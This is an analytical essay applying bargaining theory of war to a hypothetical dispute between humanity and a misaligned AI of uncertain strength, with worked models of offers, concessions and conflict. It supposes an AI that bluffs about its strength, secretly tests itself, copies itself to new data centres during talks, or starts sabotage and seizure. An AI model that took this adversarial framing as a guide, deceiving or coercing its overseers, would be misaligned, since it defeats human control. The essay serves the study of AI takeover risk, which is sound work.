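# Whether illegible AI capability makes conflict more likely than concession

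## What must humans and an AI know about each other to settle without a fight?

The bargaining theory of war, which political scientists developed to explain wars between states, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same territory or money. Each has some chance of taking it by force, but each could instead accept a share and keep the lives and property that a war would destroy. A few philosophers and writers on AI have recently applied the theory to humanity and an AI whose goals conflict with human ones and whose power makes the outcome of a fight uncertain. The AI could be a single system or many that can act as a unit.

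Such an AI and the humans around it might dispute who controls data centres, whether humans may switch the AI off, or whether it may improve itself. Conflict is an open attempt by either side to impose its will by force, sabotage or seizure, with losses to both. A settlement is any division of the disputed thing that both sides accept without conflict. Humans make a concession if they give up control or resources to reach a settlement.

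People often use "capability" and "strength" interchangeably, but they are different. An AI's capability is what it can do, as tests or use might show. Its strength is its chance of winning a fight with humans. Capability contributes to strength, but a system that writes excellent code may still depend on power stations that humans guard. An AI's strength is illegible when the humans facing it cannot estimate it well enough to set terms for a settlement.

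### The puzzle and the bargaining range

Fearon (1995), a political scientist, gave the theory its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He starts from the fact that wars are costly and yet keep happening. Whoever wins, both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war. If a leader expects to gain more from war than it costs, that explains why the leader prefers war to getting nothing, but not why the leader prefers it to a deal that gives the same gains without the costs of fighting.

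Simple arithmetic shows that a suitable deal exists. Let everything in dispute be worth 1, and let x be the AI's share, so that humans keep 1 - x. If they fight, the AI takes everything with probability p and gets nothing with probability 1 - p. Whoever wins, fighting reduces the AI's payoff by c_A and the humans' payoff by c_H, measured in the same units.

- The AI can expect p - c_A from a conflict, so it will refuse any share smaller than that.
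- Humans can expect 1 - p - c_H. They will accept a settlement as long as 1 - x is at least this much, which means that x must be no greater than p + c_H.

The shares that both sides prefer to conflict therefore run from p - c_A to p + c_H, an interval called the bargaining range. Suppose that p = 0.6 and c_A = c_H = 0.1. The AI expects 0.5 from fighting and humans expect 0.3. These add up to 0.8 because the fight destroys 0.2, which the two sides could divide between them if they stayed at peace. Any share for the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than a conflict would.

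The width of the range is c_A + c_H, which does not depend on p. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would move up to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stay the same width. An overview of the theory from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) makes the general point that power affects who gains more in a settlement but not the probability of war. An AI's strength alone is therefore no reason to expect a fight.

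The result rests on assumptions that Fearon regards as mild. The sides must recognise that some true p exists, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side can have a taste for all-or-nothing gambles. Humans usually dislike such gambles, but it is harder to say whether an AI would. Finally, the disputed thing must be divisible, though this is not very restrictive because the sides can add payments or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

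The theory is also most informative about the wide range of cases between an overwhelmingly stronger AI and a much weaker one. The philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied it to AI most fully, and *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) considers only systems with roughly human-level power. An overwhelmingly stronger system would lose almost nothing by fighting. In the formula, p approaches 1 and c_A approaches 0, so the smallest share the AI would accept approaches the whole, and humans have almost nothing left to bargain with. Much weaker systems pose little threat.

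### Why the sides cannot simply ask

If a range exists and the sides still fight, something must have kept them from finding it. The best-known answer comes from the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who wrote in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength," a line that Fearon quotes.

The arithmetic supports Blainey for disagreements in which the AI rates its own chances higher than humans do. Each side decides using its own estimate of p. If the true value is still 0.6 and the costs are still 0.1 each, but humans put p at 0.2 while the AI knows its strength, humans will give up at most 0.3. The AI will accept no less than 0.5, so no division suits both. In general, the range vanishes when the AI's estimate of its own chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than c_A + c_H. A more destructive conflict has higher costs, so a settlement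 can survive a larger disagreement.

If humans instead overestimate the AI and put p at 0.9, they believe that it will refuse anything below 0.8, and they would give up everything rather than fight. The wider range makes peace easier to reach, but the settlement may be terrible for humans. If they hand over 0.8, they keep 0.2, even though the AI would have settled for 0.5 and a fight would have left them an expected 0.3. This is a premature concession, one larger than the AI's real strength would have required.

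To explain why rational parties disagree, Fearon borrows an argument from the game theorist John Harsanyi that two rational parties with the same information about an uncertain event should arrive at the same estimate of it. If their estimates differ, at least one side must hold private information, meaning something it knows about its strength or costs that the other does not. But each side should realise that its own estimate leaves out whatever the other knows. By pooling what they know, they would reach a common estimate and could then find a deal. Ignorance alone therefore cannot explain a war between rational parties, and the explanation must be whatever stops them from sharing what they know.

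Fearon's first explanation of war is that the sides gain by misrepresenting themselves. A side that looks strong gets better terms, so a weak side has a reason to bluff. A strong side may have a reason to hide its strength, because showing how it would win could spoil a surprise or help the opponent prepare. If humans gave an AI a larger share whenever it said it was strong, a weak AI would gain by saying the same, and humans would learn nothing from the statement. In Fearon's model, statements that carry no penalty for the speaker do not change the risk of war.

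July 1914 is an example that concerns willingness to fight more than strength. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect. German leaders knew the Russians had a motive to sound determined whether or not they were. Three days earlier, the German Secretary of State had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" in a cable.

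Fearon corrects Blainey by showing that sides that agree about their relative strength can still fight if one misjudges the other's costs, since costs also set the ends of the bargaining range. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal theory, shows that a mediator can solve this problem if both sides know p, the AI's chance of winning. The mediator can propose that each side take a share equal to its chance of winning. If p is 0.6, the AI would get 0.6, which is better than the 0.6 minus costs it would expect from fighting, whatever those costs are. The same reasoning holds for the human share of 0.4, so both sides can accept without revealing their costs.

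Private information about strength is harder to overcome. An AI that expects to win will settle only for a large share, and unless the possible values of p lie close together, no single division is acceptable both to humans and to every AI they might be facing. The negotiation would therefore have to distinguish strong AIs from weak ones. A weak AI would also ask for the large share if asking were safe, so asking has to carry some risk of war. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace in this case, even if the sides could sign a binding treaty. Humans and the AI therefore most need a roughly shared estimate of p, with an error small enough that the losses from fighting still make settlement better for both.

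Fearon's second explanation is the commitment problem. Two sides can fail to make a deal that both prefer to conflict because one cannot convince the other that it will keep its word. This can happen even when each knows everything about the other, for instance when one side expects to grow stronger and could then demand new terms.

### Three meanings of "illegible"

People who call an AI's strength illegible may have quite different situations in mind, and the theory does not treat them alike.

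In one case, the AI knows its strength and humans do not. It may have found a flaw in their defences that they have missed, or worked out a plan that nobody has guarded against. This is private information in Fearon's sense, and the AI has the usual bargainer's motives to exaggerate or conceal its strength.

In another case, neither side knows how strong the AI is. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, so the AI has no record to consult and no secret about its strength to misrepresent. Goldstein says an optimist might object that a contest could be hard to predict in the same way for both parties, so they might still agree on the odds. Fearon's first explanation for war would then not apply.

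The remaining possibility is that the AI knows its strength and is willing to reveal it, but cannot prove it. Japan was in this position before its war with Russia in 1904. According to Fearon, its leaders had a better idea than the Russians of how the Japanese army would perform, and they were willing to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Humans would likewise be unable to tell an honest AI that cannot prove its strength from one that is bluffing, unless someone devised a test. A test would help because the honest AI would want to take it.

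### Conflict or compromise?

If an AI's strength is illegible in one of these ways, humans might refuse terms they ought to accept and end up fighting. They might also settle, perhaps conceding far more than they needed to. Writers who accept the same bargaining theory disagree about which outcome to expect.

Goldstein argued in *AI and Society* in July 2025 that information failures make conflict likely, because AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure and humans and AIs may analyse evidence so differently that they reach very different estimates of p. Goldstein also expects people to underrate AIs, which would make war more likely. Many doubt that AI systems could ever be full agents, and leaders who see them as docile tools may put their own chance of victory at 1. Such leaders would offer an AI no more than c_H, what they would give up to avoid the trouble of a fight. Bluffs could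 add to the danger, since they may work better when people are already unsure. The argument is weakest on the direction of the error, because poor measurement explains why humans would misjudge an AI but not why they would underrate it. People who overrated it would be more likely to give way than to fight.

Matthew Barnett, who has since joined the AI startup Mechanize, expects compromise. In April 2024 comments on a forum post by Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he cited Fearon's article to argue that war is usually costlier and riskier than trade for rational parties "with adequate levels of information" who are able to negotiate. He argued that this holds even when their goals conflict, because the standard models already assume that the parties care nothing for each other, and they rarely predict war as the normal state of affairs. Wei Dai,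 a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, replied with a case in which the AIs think they will win with 99% probability and humans give themselves 50%. In the notation above, the two estimates of p are 0.99 and 0.5, so the combined costs of fighting would have to reach 0.49, about half of everything at stake, before any deal could suit both. Barnett granted that human irrationality could start such a war and that the chance might exceed 10%, but denied that war was the default, since people are already irrational about one another and most of them are not living in a war zone at any given time. The reply in the thread was that people can check their expectations about human wars against many past ones, but have nothing similar for a war with AIs. Barnett's forecast depends on the parties having adequate information, which illegible strength puts in doubt.

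## If humans do not know how strong the AI is, do they fight or concede?

Barnett and Dai were arguing about two sides that each have a definite estimate of p, the AI's chance of winning. When the AI's strength is illegible, humans must choose an offer without knowing whether the AI is weak or strong, and an offer just large enough for a weak AI is too small for a strong one.

*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) sets out a simple model of the choice between fighting and conceding. The model has two states, one of them unsure of the other's military strength, but humans can take the place of the unsure state.

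### One offer, two possible AIs

The AI is either strong, and would win a conflict with probability p_h, or weak, and would win with the lower probability p_w. The AI knows which it is, but humans do not and assign probability q to its being strong. Both sides know how much a conflict would harm each of them. The AI starts with less than even a weak AI could expect to gain by fighting, so humans cannot avoid conflict by offering nothing. Humans make a single offer. If the AI accepts, the dispute ends, and if it refuses, the two sides fight.

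The AI accepts any share worth at least what it expects from fighting, which is p_h - c_A for a strong AI and p_w - c_A for a weak one. Humans therefore have only two sensible offers. Either kind of AI would accept the generous offer, p_h - c_A, but only a weak one would accept the low offer, p_w - c_A. An offer in between would give a weak AI more than it needs to accept and still lead to a fight with a strong one. An offer below p_w - c_A would lead to a fight even with a weak AI, which would leave humans worse off than making the low offer.

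Humans can regret either choice. If they make the generous offer and the AI is weak, they have given away p_h - p_w more than they needed to. If they make the low offer and the AI is strong, they get a conflict and end up worse off by c_A + c_H than if they had been generous. (The AI's costs count because a strong AI will accept c_A less than its chance of winning in order to avoid a fight, and humans keep the difference.) The low offer is the better bet when

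(1 - q)(p_h - p_w) > q(c_A + c_H),

which is the same as saying that q is below the threshold

k = (p_h - p_w) / (p_h - p_w + c_A + c_H).

This is Slantchev and Tarar's first proposition. If q is above k, humans make the generous offer and nobody fights. If q is below k, they make the low offer, and conflict follows if the AI is strong.

### The same ignorance, two different outcomes

Suppose that a strong AI wins with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.3, that fighting reduces the AI's payoff by 0.1, and that humans think the two kinds are equally likely, so q = 0.5. The generous offer is 0.7, which leaves humans with 0.3 for certain. The low offer is 0.2, which a weak AI accepts, leaving humans with 0.8.

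If humans would also lose 0.1 in a conflict, they can expect 1 - 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting a strong AI. The low offer is then worth 0.45 on average, halfway between 0.8 and 0.1, which is more than the 0.30 they would get by conceding. The threshold k is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, well above q. Humans therefore make the low offer, and half the time it leads to conflict.

Now suppose a conflict does 0.6 worth of damage to humans, perhaps because it would wreck power grids and hospitals that they need and the AI does not. Fighting a strong AI is now worth -0.4 to them, which is worse than surrendering everything in dispute without a fight. The average value of the low offer falls to 0.20, k falls to 0.42, and humans concede 0.7, even if the AI is weak and would have settled for 0.2.

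Humans who do not know how strong the AI is may fight or concede, depending on how damaging a conflict would be. They know the same amount about the AI in both cases, so their uncertainty alone does not determine which they do.

In this model, however, conflict becomes more likely the less humans know about the AI's strength. When the two kinds of AI are equally likely, humans gamble if the gap between p_h and p_w is larger than the combined costs of fighting, and concede if it is smaller. Suppose the combined costs are 0.2 and humans know the AI's chance of winning is either 0.5 or 0.6. Then k is 0.33, and they make the generous offer, which concedes at most 0.1 more than necessary. If the two possibilities are instead 0.3 and 0.8, the generous offer could concede 0.5 more than necessary, so they risk a fight.

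The choice looks starker with only two possible strengths than it would be in practice. Suppose instead that the AI's chance of winning, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. If humans raise their offer slightly, they avoid conflict with a few more of the possible AIs, but they also give slightly more to every AI that would have accepted anyway. The gain and the loss balance when the offer is just enough to satisfy every AI with p up to 0.3 + c_A + c_H.

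With combined costs of 0.2, humans offer 0.4, which satisfies AIs up to p = 0.5. In 60% of cases the AI is stronger than that and fights. The weakest AI receives 0.4 when it would have accepted 0.2. So the offer risks conflict with strong AIs and makes a premature concession to weak ones. If humans know less about the AI's strength, the range widens and conflict becomes more likely. If the combined costs are at least as large as the width of the range, humans offer enough to satisfy every possible AI and there is no conflict.

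### What a wrong belief costs

So far, q has been both the probability humans assign to the AI being strong and the true probability. Suppose now that the true probability is still 0.5, but humans believe it is something else. Their mistake does not change how the AI responds to an offer, because the AI only compares the offer with what it would get by fighting.

Suppose conflict lowers humans' payoff by 0.6 and the AI is strong half the time. Humans should then concede, which gives them 0.30. If they believe the probability q that the AI is strong is only 0.2, below the 0.42 threshold for conceding, they make the low offer instead. They expect it to give them 0.56 on average, but it gives them 0.20 because a strong AI fights. Underrating the AI therefore loses them 0.10.

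When conflict lowers humans' payoff by only 0.1, they should gamble on the low offer. If they overrate the AI and believe that q is 0.9, which is above the threshold of 0.71, they make the generous offer instead. No conflict follows, but they keep 0.30 instead of the 0.45 that the low offer would have brought them on average, a loss of 0.15.

If humans knew the AI's strength, they would offer 0.7 to a strong AI and 0.2 to a weak one. They would never have to fight, and they would keep 0.55 on average, however damaging a conflict would have been.

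| Cost of conflict to humans | What humans know or believe | Offer to the AI | Chance of conflict | Humans' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The AI's actual strength | 0.7 if strong, 0.2 if weak | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | q = 0.5 (correct) | 0.2 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | q = 0.9 (too high) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | The AI's actual strength | 0.7 if strong, 0.2 if weak | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | q = 0.5 (correct) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 |
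| 0.6 | q = 0.2 (too low) | 0.2 | 50% | 0.20 |

Even humans who judge the odds perfectly do worse than they would if they knew the AI's strength, by 0.10 when fighting does little damage and 0.25 when it does a lot. Misjudging the odds adds another 0.15 to the loss in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

A wrong belief harms humans only if it moves them across the threshold for conceding. If a conflict lowers their payoff by 0.1, they make the same low offer whether they believe q is 0.2 or 0.5. Underrating the AI therefore hurts humans when a conflict would be damaging enough that they should have conceded, and overrating it hurts them when the damage would be small enough that they should have held out.

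The examples assume that the AI is as likely to be strong as weak, which limits how bad either mistake can be. If the true q were 0.9 and a conflict cost humans 0.6, a low offer would lead to conflict nine times in ten, and humans would average -0.28 instead of the 0.30 they would get by conceding. Humans can lose up to c_A + c_H from a mistaken low offer, and they lose that much when the AI is certain to be strong. They lose at most p_h - p_w from a mistaken generous offer, which cannot exceed the whole of what is in dispute. The loss from underrating a strong AI has no such limit, because a conflict can destroy things that were never in dispute. This difference matters little, though, if the dispute is over control of everything humans have.

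The two mistakes also differ in who gains. Conflict destroys value, and a strong AI that fights after a low offer gets 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7 on average, the same as the generous offer would have given it. A premature concession destroys no value but gives a weak AI an extra 0.5 at the humans' expense, so a weak AI gains if humans mistake it for a strong one.

### Why uncertain strength is worse than uncertain costs

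Humans in the ultimatum model choose to risk conflict. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, asked whether any bargaining procedure, including mediation or a longer negotiation, could guarantee peace.

The two political scientists used a result from economics called the revelation principle to determine whether any negotiating procedure could guarantee peace, without checking each one. Any outcome the sides can reach under a complicated procedure can also be reached under a simple one, in which each side reports what it privately knows and the rules make honesty its best choice. So if no simple procedure guarantees peace, no procedure does. They assumed that neither side has to accept terms worse than it expects from fighting, a condition they call voluntary agreements. They also assumed that both sides start from the same probabilities about what each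 might be hiding, and that a side's own secret tells it nothing about the other's.

When the sides agree on p and only their costs are secret, there is always a procedure that guarantees peace, such as the mediator's proposal that Baliga and Sjöström describe. Fey and Ramsay add that if costs might be as low as zero, any such procedure must give each side, on average, a share equal to its chance of winning. Under these procedures, an AI that would suffer little from a conflict therefore gets no better terms, on average, than one that would suffer badly.

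When costs are known but each side's strength is secret, peace is possible only if the sum of two chances meets a condition. The first is the chance that the strongest AI humans might be facing would beat them, averaged over the strengths the humans might be hiding. The second is the chance that the strongest human side the AI might be facing would beat it, averaged over the strengths the AI might be hiding.

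- If the total exceeds 1 by more than c_A + c_H, no procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace.
- If it exceeds 1 by c_A + c_H or less, at least one procedure can.

In the worked example, only the AI knows whether it is strong or weak. Humans would win a conflict with probability 0.2 against a strong AI and 0.7 against a weak one. They consider the two equally likely, so they put their chance of winning at 0.45. A strong AI knows that its own chance is 0.8. These estimates add up to 1.25, or 0.25 more than 1. If conflict would cost each side 0.1, the combined cost of 0.2 is less than that excess, so no mediator or exchange of messages can rule out a fight.

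In this case, guaranteeing peace requires offering terms that a strong AI would accept, which means 0.7. A weak AI must also get 0.7, because otherwise it could act like a strong AI to get the same terms. Humans would be left with 0.3, but they could expect 0.45 - 0.1 = 0.35 from fighting an AI of unknown strength, so they would refuse. Fey and Ramsay note that a third party could make the deal acceptable with a subsidy, which here would have to be at least 0.05. It is hard to say who would provide that subsidy in a dispute between humanity and an AI.

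If a conflict would cost humans 0.6, the combined costs are 0.7 and a peaceful procedure exists, such as the generous offer. Between these cases, humans could have a guaranteed peace but would not choose it. For example, if a conflict would cost them 0.3, the combined costs are 0.4. A mediator could keep the peace by fixing the AI's share at 0.7, leaving humans 0.3, because they would expect only 0.15 from fighting. But if humans can make their own offer, they will choose the low one, which gives them 0.35 on average but carries an even chance of conflict. Fey and Ramsay find a similar gap in a 2003 model by William Reed, in which the chance of winning can lie anywhere in a range. If all values are equally likely, a peaceful procedure exists once the combined costs reach half the width of the range, but an ultimatum keeps the peace only when they reach the full width.

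Another of their results is that, as long as greater strength always means a greater chance of winning, a side can expect to gain from being stronger only if there is some risk of war. Humans who want to be certain of peace must therefore give any AI terms as good as a strong one would get, which is a premature concession if the AI is weak. If they try to give weak AIs less, they risk a conflict with strong ones. They can choose how much of each risk to accept, but no way of negotiating removes both.

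*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) explains why uncertainty about strength differs from uncertainty about costs. If the AI hides its costs of fighting, humans only need to estimate how likely it is to fight, because those costs don't affect how humans would fare in the fight. If it hides its strength, the same strength that leads it to demand more also makes humans fare worse in a fight. Humans then have to work out which possible AIs would choose to fight, and prepare to face one of those.

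### Would rational sides really fight over this?

Political scientists use the term "mutual optimism" for Blainey's idea that wars begin when both sides expect to do well by fighting. Fey and Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that mutual optimism cannot cause a war between rational opponents. A rational side should become less confident when it sees that its opponent is willing to fight, because the opponent probably knows something encouraging about its own strength.

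A dice game illustrates the argument. Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and say whether they want to bet on having the higher one. The bet goes ahead only if both agree, and each then pays a small fee. Suppose Alice rolls a 4. At first she likes her odds, since three of Bob's possible numbers lose to hers and only two beat it. But Bob would never bet on a 3 or less, so if he agrees, he has at least a 4 and Alice can at best tie. So neither of them bets on a 4, and the same reasoning then rules out betting on a 5. That leaves only the 6s, and two players who both hold a 6 would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so nobody ever bets.

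Their theorem replaces the dice with private information about strength. It assumes that the two sides start from the same probabilities, that war happens only if both stand firm, and that both know when it is about to happen. Either side can always choose a negotiated settlement instead, on terms that do not depend on either side's behavior during the crisis. Under these assumptions, war never occurs in equilibrium. The proof averages over all the situations in which the sides would fight. In that average, their chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares under the settlement. Fighting also causes losses, so the two sides cannot both be right to expect more from it than from settling.

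The theorem still holds if leaders are somewhat irrational, such as when they ignore unwelcome news or fail to notice what a missing signal implies. But it can fail if they rule out the truth altogether. Goldstein worries about leaders who are certain of victory. If the AI were in fact able to fight, those leaders would have ruled out the truth, so we could not rely on the theorem.

Slantchev and Tarar wrote their paper largely as a reply to this theorem. Their main complaint is that it assumes one side can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1 and would lose 1/4 by fighting, whether or not it wins, so each expects 1/4 from war. The proposed settlement gives one side 4/5 and the other 1/5. The second side would do better by fighting, but under the theorem's assumptions the first can choose the settlement and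 the second must accept it. That assumption is reasonable for a bet, which anyone can decline, but not for a war, because a side can't decline to be attacked.

Fey and Ramsay had also objected to models in which a refused offer leads straight to war. If the AI refuses the low offer, humans learn that it is strong and would now prefer to make the generous offer, which they could do over a hotline. On this view, the war happens because the model leaves out this chance to talk after a refusal.

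Slantchev and Tarar answered by adding the hotline to their own model, so that the side making offers can always stop a war by making another offer. The result is no war and no concessions. Humans with such a hotline would have no reason to offer the AI anything, because they could answer every refusal with another worthless offer and keep what they had forever. Without the hotline, humans offer something because a refusal might lead to a fight.

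They also showed that humans may not learn enough from a refusal to prevent a conflict. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and a fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The best opening offer for humans is 0.15, which only the weakest AI accepts. After a refusal, humans know they face one of the two stronger kinds, with even odds between them. If they could make one more final offer, the lower option of 0.4 would be better as long as the chance of facing the strongest AI was below 5/9. They would therefore offer 0.4, which the strongest AI would also refuse.

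In a May 2011 draft of *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay object that only one side in Slantchev and Tarar's model has private information, so optimism in it cannot be mutual. They compare the mutual optimism theory to a mistake about offices shared by two graduate students. The light is on in an office when either student is there, so it would be wrong to see both students in a lit office and conclude that the light is on because both are there. Similarly, they prove that in games where either side can start a war and the peaceful terms do not depend on bargaining, if war occurs at all, it also occurs in some cases where the two sides are not both optimistic.

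Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, added that Slantchev and Tarar's definition of optimism makes the result "essentially tautological". Slantchev and Tarar call the side making the offer optimistic when q is below k, which is exactly when it chooses to risk war. Also, when q is below k, the chance of war equals q, so war becomes less likely as that side grows more optimistic. This is a fair point about humans whose optimism is justified, since they are unlikely to meet a strong AI. If their optimism is mistaken, the chance of conflict depends on the true q and stays high however confident they feel.

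When both sides have secrets, they may fight even though each expects to do worse by fighting than by keeping the peace. In an example adapted from Fey and Ramsay's 2019 paper, humans and an AI each have a one in three chance of a hidden vulnerability. A side without one beats a side with one 65% of the time, and otherwise the odds are even. If everything in dispute is worth 1, each side can get 0.5 by keeping the peace, and a fight lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A side without the vulnerability expects to win 55% of the time on average, so its expected payoff from fighting is 0.45, which is less than it gets from peace. A vulnerable side expects even less from fighting.

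But suppose each side expects the other to hold back if vulnerable and attack otherwise. A side's decision then matters only if its opponent holds back, and an opponent that holds back must be vulnerable. Attacking a vulnerable opponent is worth 0.65 - 0.1 = 0.55, more than the 0.5 from holding back. Every side without the vulnerability therefore attacks, and war breaks out in eight cases out of nine. Peace is also an equilibrium if both sides expect it. The sides have the same information about their strength in both equilibria, and only their expectations about each other differ.

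Much of this argument is about what counts as the cause of a war. Both pairs of political scientists accept that a side making an ultimatum can rationally risk one. For humans and an AI, the important disagreement is over whether either side can secure peace by itself. Slantchev and Tarar seem to be right that neither can. An AI that prefers sabotage to the terms on offer can begin it without human consent, and humans can likewise decide to seize the AI's data centres without its agreement. Fey and Ramsay's later papers also study wars that either side can start alone.

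### What the model leaves out

The most obvious simplification is that humans get only one offer. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) point out that many models of crisis bargaining turn the first offer into a "hair-trigger decision" between agreement and war. They studied a version with alternating offers and uncertainty about costs, and found that bargaining could end peacefully.

Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, showed that when only one side has a secret, a longer negotiation leads to the same risk of war and the same division as some take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the simplification matters less than one might expect. All the AIs that settle must receive the same terms, because any AI offered less could copy the behaviour of one offered more. AIs weak enough to prefer those terms to fighting accept them, and the rest fight, as they would after an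 ultimatum. Fey and Kenkel also found no significant link between ultimatums and war in real international crises.

Their result excludes surprise attacks and any bargaining that changes what a war would be worth, which limits how well it applies to AI. An AI that copied itself to new data centres during the talks would raise its own p, and humans who used the time to guard their power stations would lower it. Delay could make conflict more or less likely, depending on whom it favoured.

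The model also gives humans all the bargaining power. If the AI made the offer, humans would have to infer its strength from a demand for 0.7, and a weak AI might make the same demand as a bluff. In a later paper on cases where one side can set the rules of bargaining, Leventoglu found that the likelihood of war depends on what the secret is about and which side holds it.

In the original model, both sides also share a prior, since they both know q, the true chance that the AI is strong. With no past conflicts between humans and AIs to go by, two well-informed people could disagree widely about q without either making an obvious mistake. Fey and Ramsay showed in 2007 that rational sides with different priors can behave just like sides that share a prior but process information badly. The protection their theorem offers can therefore fail even if everyone reasons well. The AI in the ultimatum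 model is also certain of its own strength, which a real AI might not be.

The model also assumes that both sides care only about average payoffs. Risk-averse humans would make the generous offer at lower values of q than k implies.

Finally, the model assumes that everyone keeps their promises, so an AI that accepts 0.7 never demands more. When a conflict would reduce humans' payoff by 0.6, they concede because keeping 0.30 is better than a gamble worth 0.20. But if they expected the AI to use its larger share to demand more, until they were left with 0.15, they would gamble by making the low offer instead.

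## What if the AI does not know its own strength either?

In the ultimatum model, only the AI knows its strength, but a real AI might be almost as uncertain as humans are. Most of Goldstein's reasons why the odds are hard to judge apply to both sides. For example, the fighting might be over networks and data instead of territory, and biological and chemical weapons might do nothing to an AI.

### Shared ignorance

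In the earlier example, a strong AI wins with probability 0.8, a weak one wins with probability 0.3, the two are equally likely, and conflict reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. When the AI knew its own strength, humans made the low offer, which led to conflict half the time. If the AI does not know either, both sides put its chance of winning at 0.55. They can then settle, because the AI will accept any share of at least 0.45 and humans will give up as much as 0.65. Humans offer 0.45 and keep 0.55, which is what they would keep on average if everyone knew the AI's strength. The offer is more than a weak AI would need and less than a strong one would accept if it knew its strength, but neither side knows which kind it is.

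Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree even if neither side knows anything the other doesn't, because they may analyse the same data in different ways. Harsanyi's argument that rational parties with the same information should agree applies only if they start from the same prior. Goldstein therefore has to assume either that humans and AIs have different priors, which is plausible when there are no past conflicts to learn from, or that at least one of them reasons badly.

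Such a disagreement prevents a settlement only if the AI rates itself higher than humans do, by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Different methods of analysis could just as easily lead the AI to rate itself lower, which would make settlement easier. Today's language models learn largely from human writing, which may keep their estimates closer to ours than Goldstein fears. His proposals include building AI systems that analyse information in similar ways to humans.

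### Why a tight offer encourages secret tests

Even if both sides start out equally ignorant, one of them may decide to find out more. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, model a state that can privately learn its own strength before it receives an offer, for example through secret exercises or weapons tests. Their paper is about states, so applying it to an AI that could test itself is an inference. With an AI in that role, the game runs as follows:

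1. Neither side knows the AI's strength, but both know the range it could lie in.
2. The AI can pay a cost to learn its exact strength. Humans cannot see whether it has done so.
3. Humans make a single offer.
4. The AI accepts or fights.

Suppose the AI's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, and a conflict would do damage worth 0.1 to the AI and 0.3 to humans. An AI that has not tested itself expects 0.55 - 0.1 = 0.45 from fighting. If humans are sure it has not tested itself, they offer exactly 0.45.

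This tight offer is the best one for humans when the AI does not know its own strength. It leaves the AI indifferent between accepting and fighting, so any news about its strength could decide which it does. Half the time, a test would show that the AI is stronger than average, and fighting would then be worth 0.125 more than the offer, on average. The test is therefore worth 0.0625 to the AI, more than it would be at any other offer, because the AI would accept a more generous offer unless it proved much stronger than average, and would fight over a lower one unless it proved much weaker.

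If a test lowers the AI's payoff by more than 0.0625, the AI does not take it and there is no conflict. If a test lowers the payoff by almost nothing, the AI always takes it. Humans expect this and offer 0.6, which is enough for any AI whose chance of winning is at most 0.7. The strongest fifth of possible AIs refuse and fight.

Between these cases, neither pattern is stable. If humans expected a test, they would offer 0.6, but an AI that expected that offer would gain only 0.01 from a test, too little to make testing worthwhile. If they expected no test, they would offer 0.45, and the AI would test itself after all. In equilibrium, the AI tests itself some of the time, and humans make an offer that leaves it indifferent between testing and not testing.

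| Cost of a test to the AI | How often the AI tests itself | Humans' offer | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 100% | 0.60 | 20% |
| 0.04 | 83% | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.06 | 78% | 0.46 | 38% |
| Above 0.0625 | 0% | 0.45 | 0% |

When a test takes more resources, the AI tests itself less often, which lowers the risk of conflict. But the offer also has to fall to keep testing worthwhile, so more of the AIs that have tested themselves refuse it. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger, so conflict is most likely when a test takes almost too many resources to be worth running.

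Moderate testing costs can cause conflict in another way if the uncertainty is large compared with the costs of fighting. Suppose that a conflict would cost humans only 0.1. Their best offer to an AI that has tested itself is then 0.40, less than the 0.45 that an untested AI expects from fighting. When testing costs are moderate, humans sometimes make this low offer to an untested AI. It fights, even though it would have accepted 0.45 and humans would have preferred giving it that much to fighting. A test would have made peace more likely, because the AI might have found that it was weak. With these numbers the effect is tiny, and the chance of conflict peaks at 60.5%, compared with 60% when testing costs are low.

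In this model, more uncertainty about capability never makes war less likely and often makes it more likely. Uncertainty about the AI's private costs of fighting can make war less likely if that uncertainty is large and tests are moderately costly. In both cases, humans respond to greater uncertainty by cutting their offer to an AI that may have tested itself. If only the AI's costs are unknown, they cut the offer slowly enough that testing becomes more attractive, so the AI tests itself more often and sometimes learns that it should accept.

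If the AI's chance of winning is unknown, humans cut their offer twice as fast. The AI that is only just willing to accept is weaker than average, so humans have less to fear from fighting it. At such a low offer, the AI will probably fight whatever the result of a test, so testing is less valuable and the AI tests itself less often. An AI that hasn't tested itself rejects the low offer.

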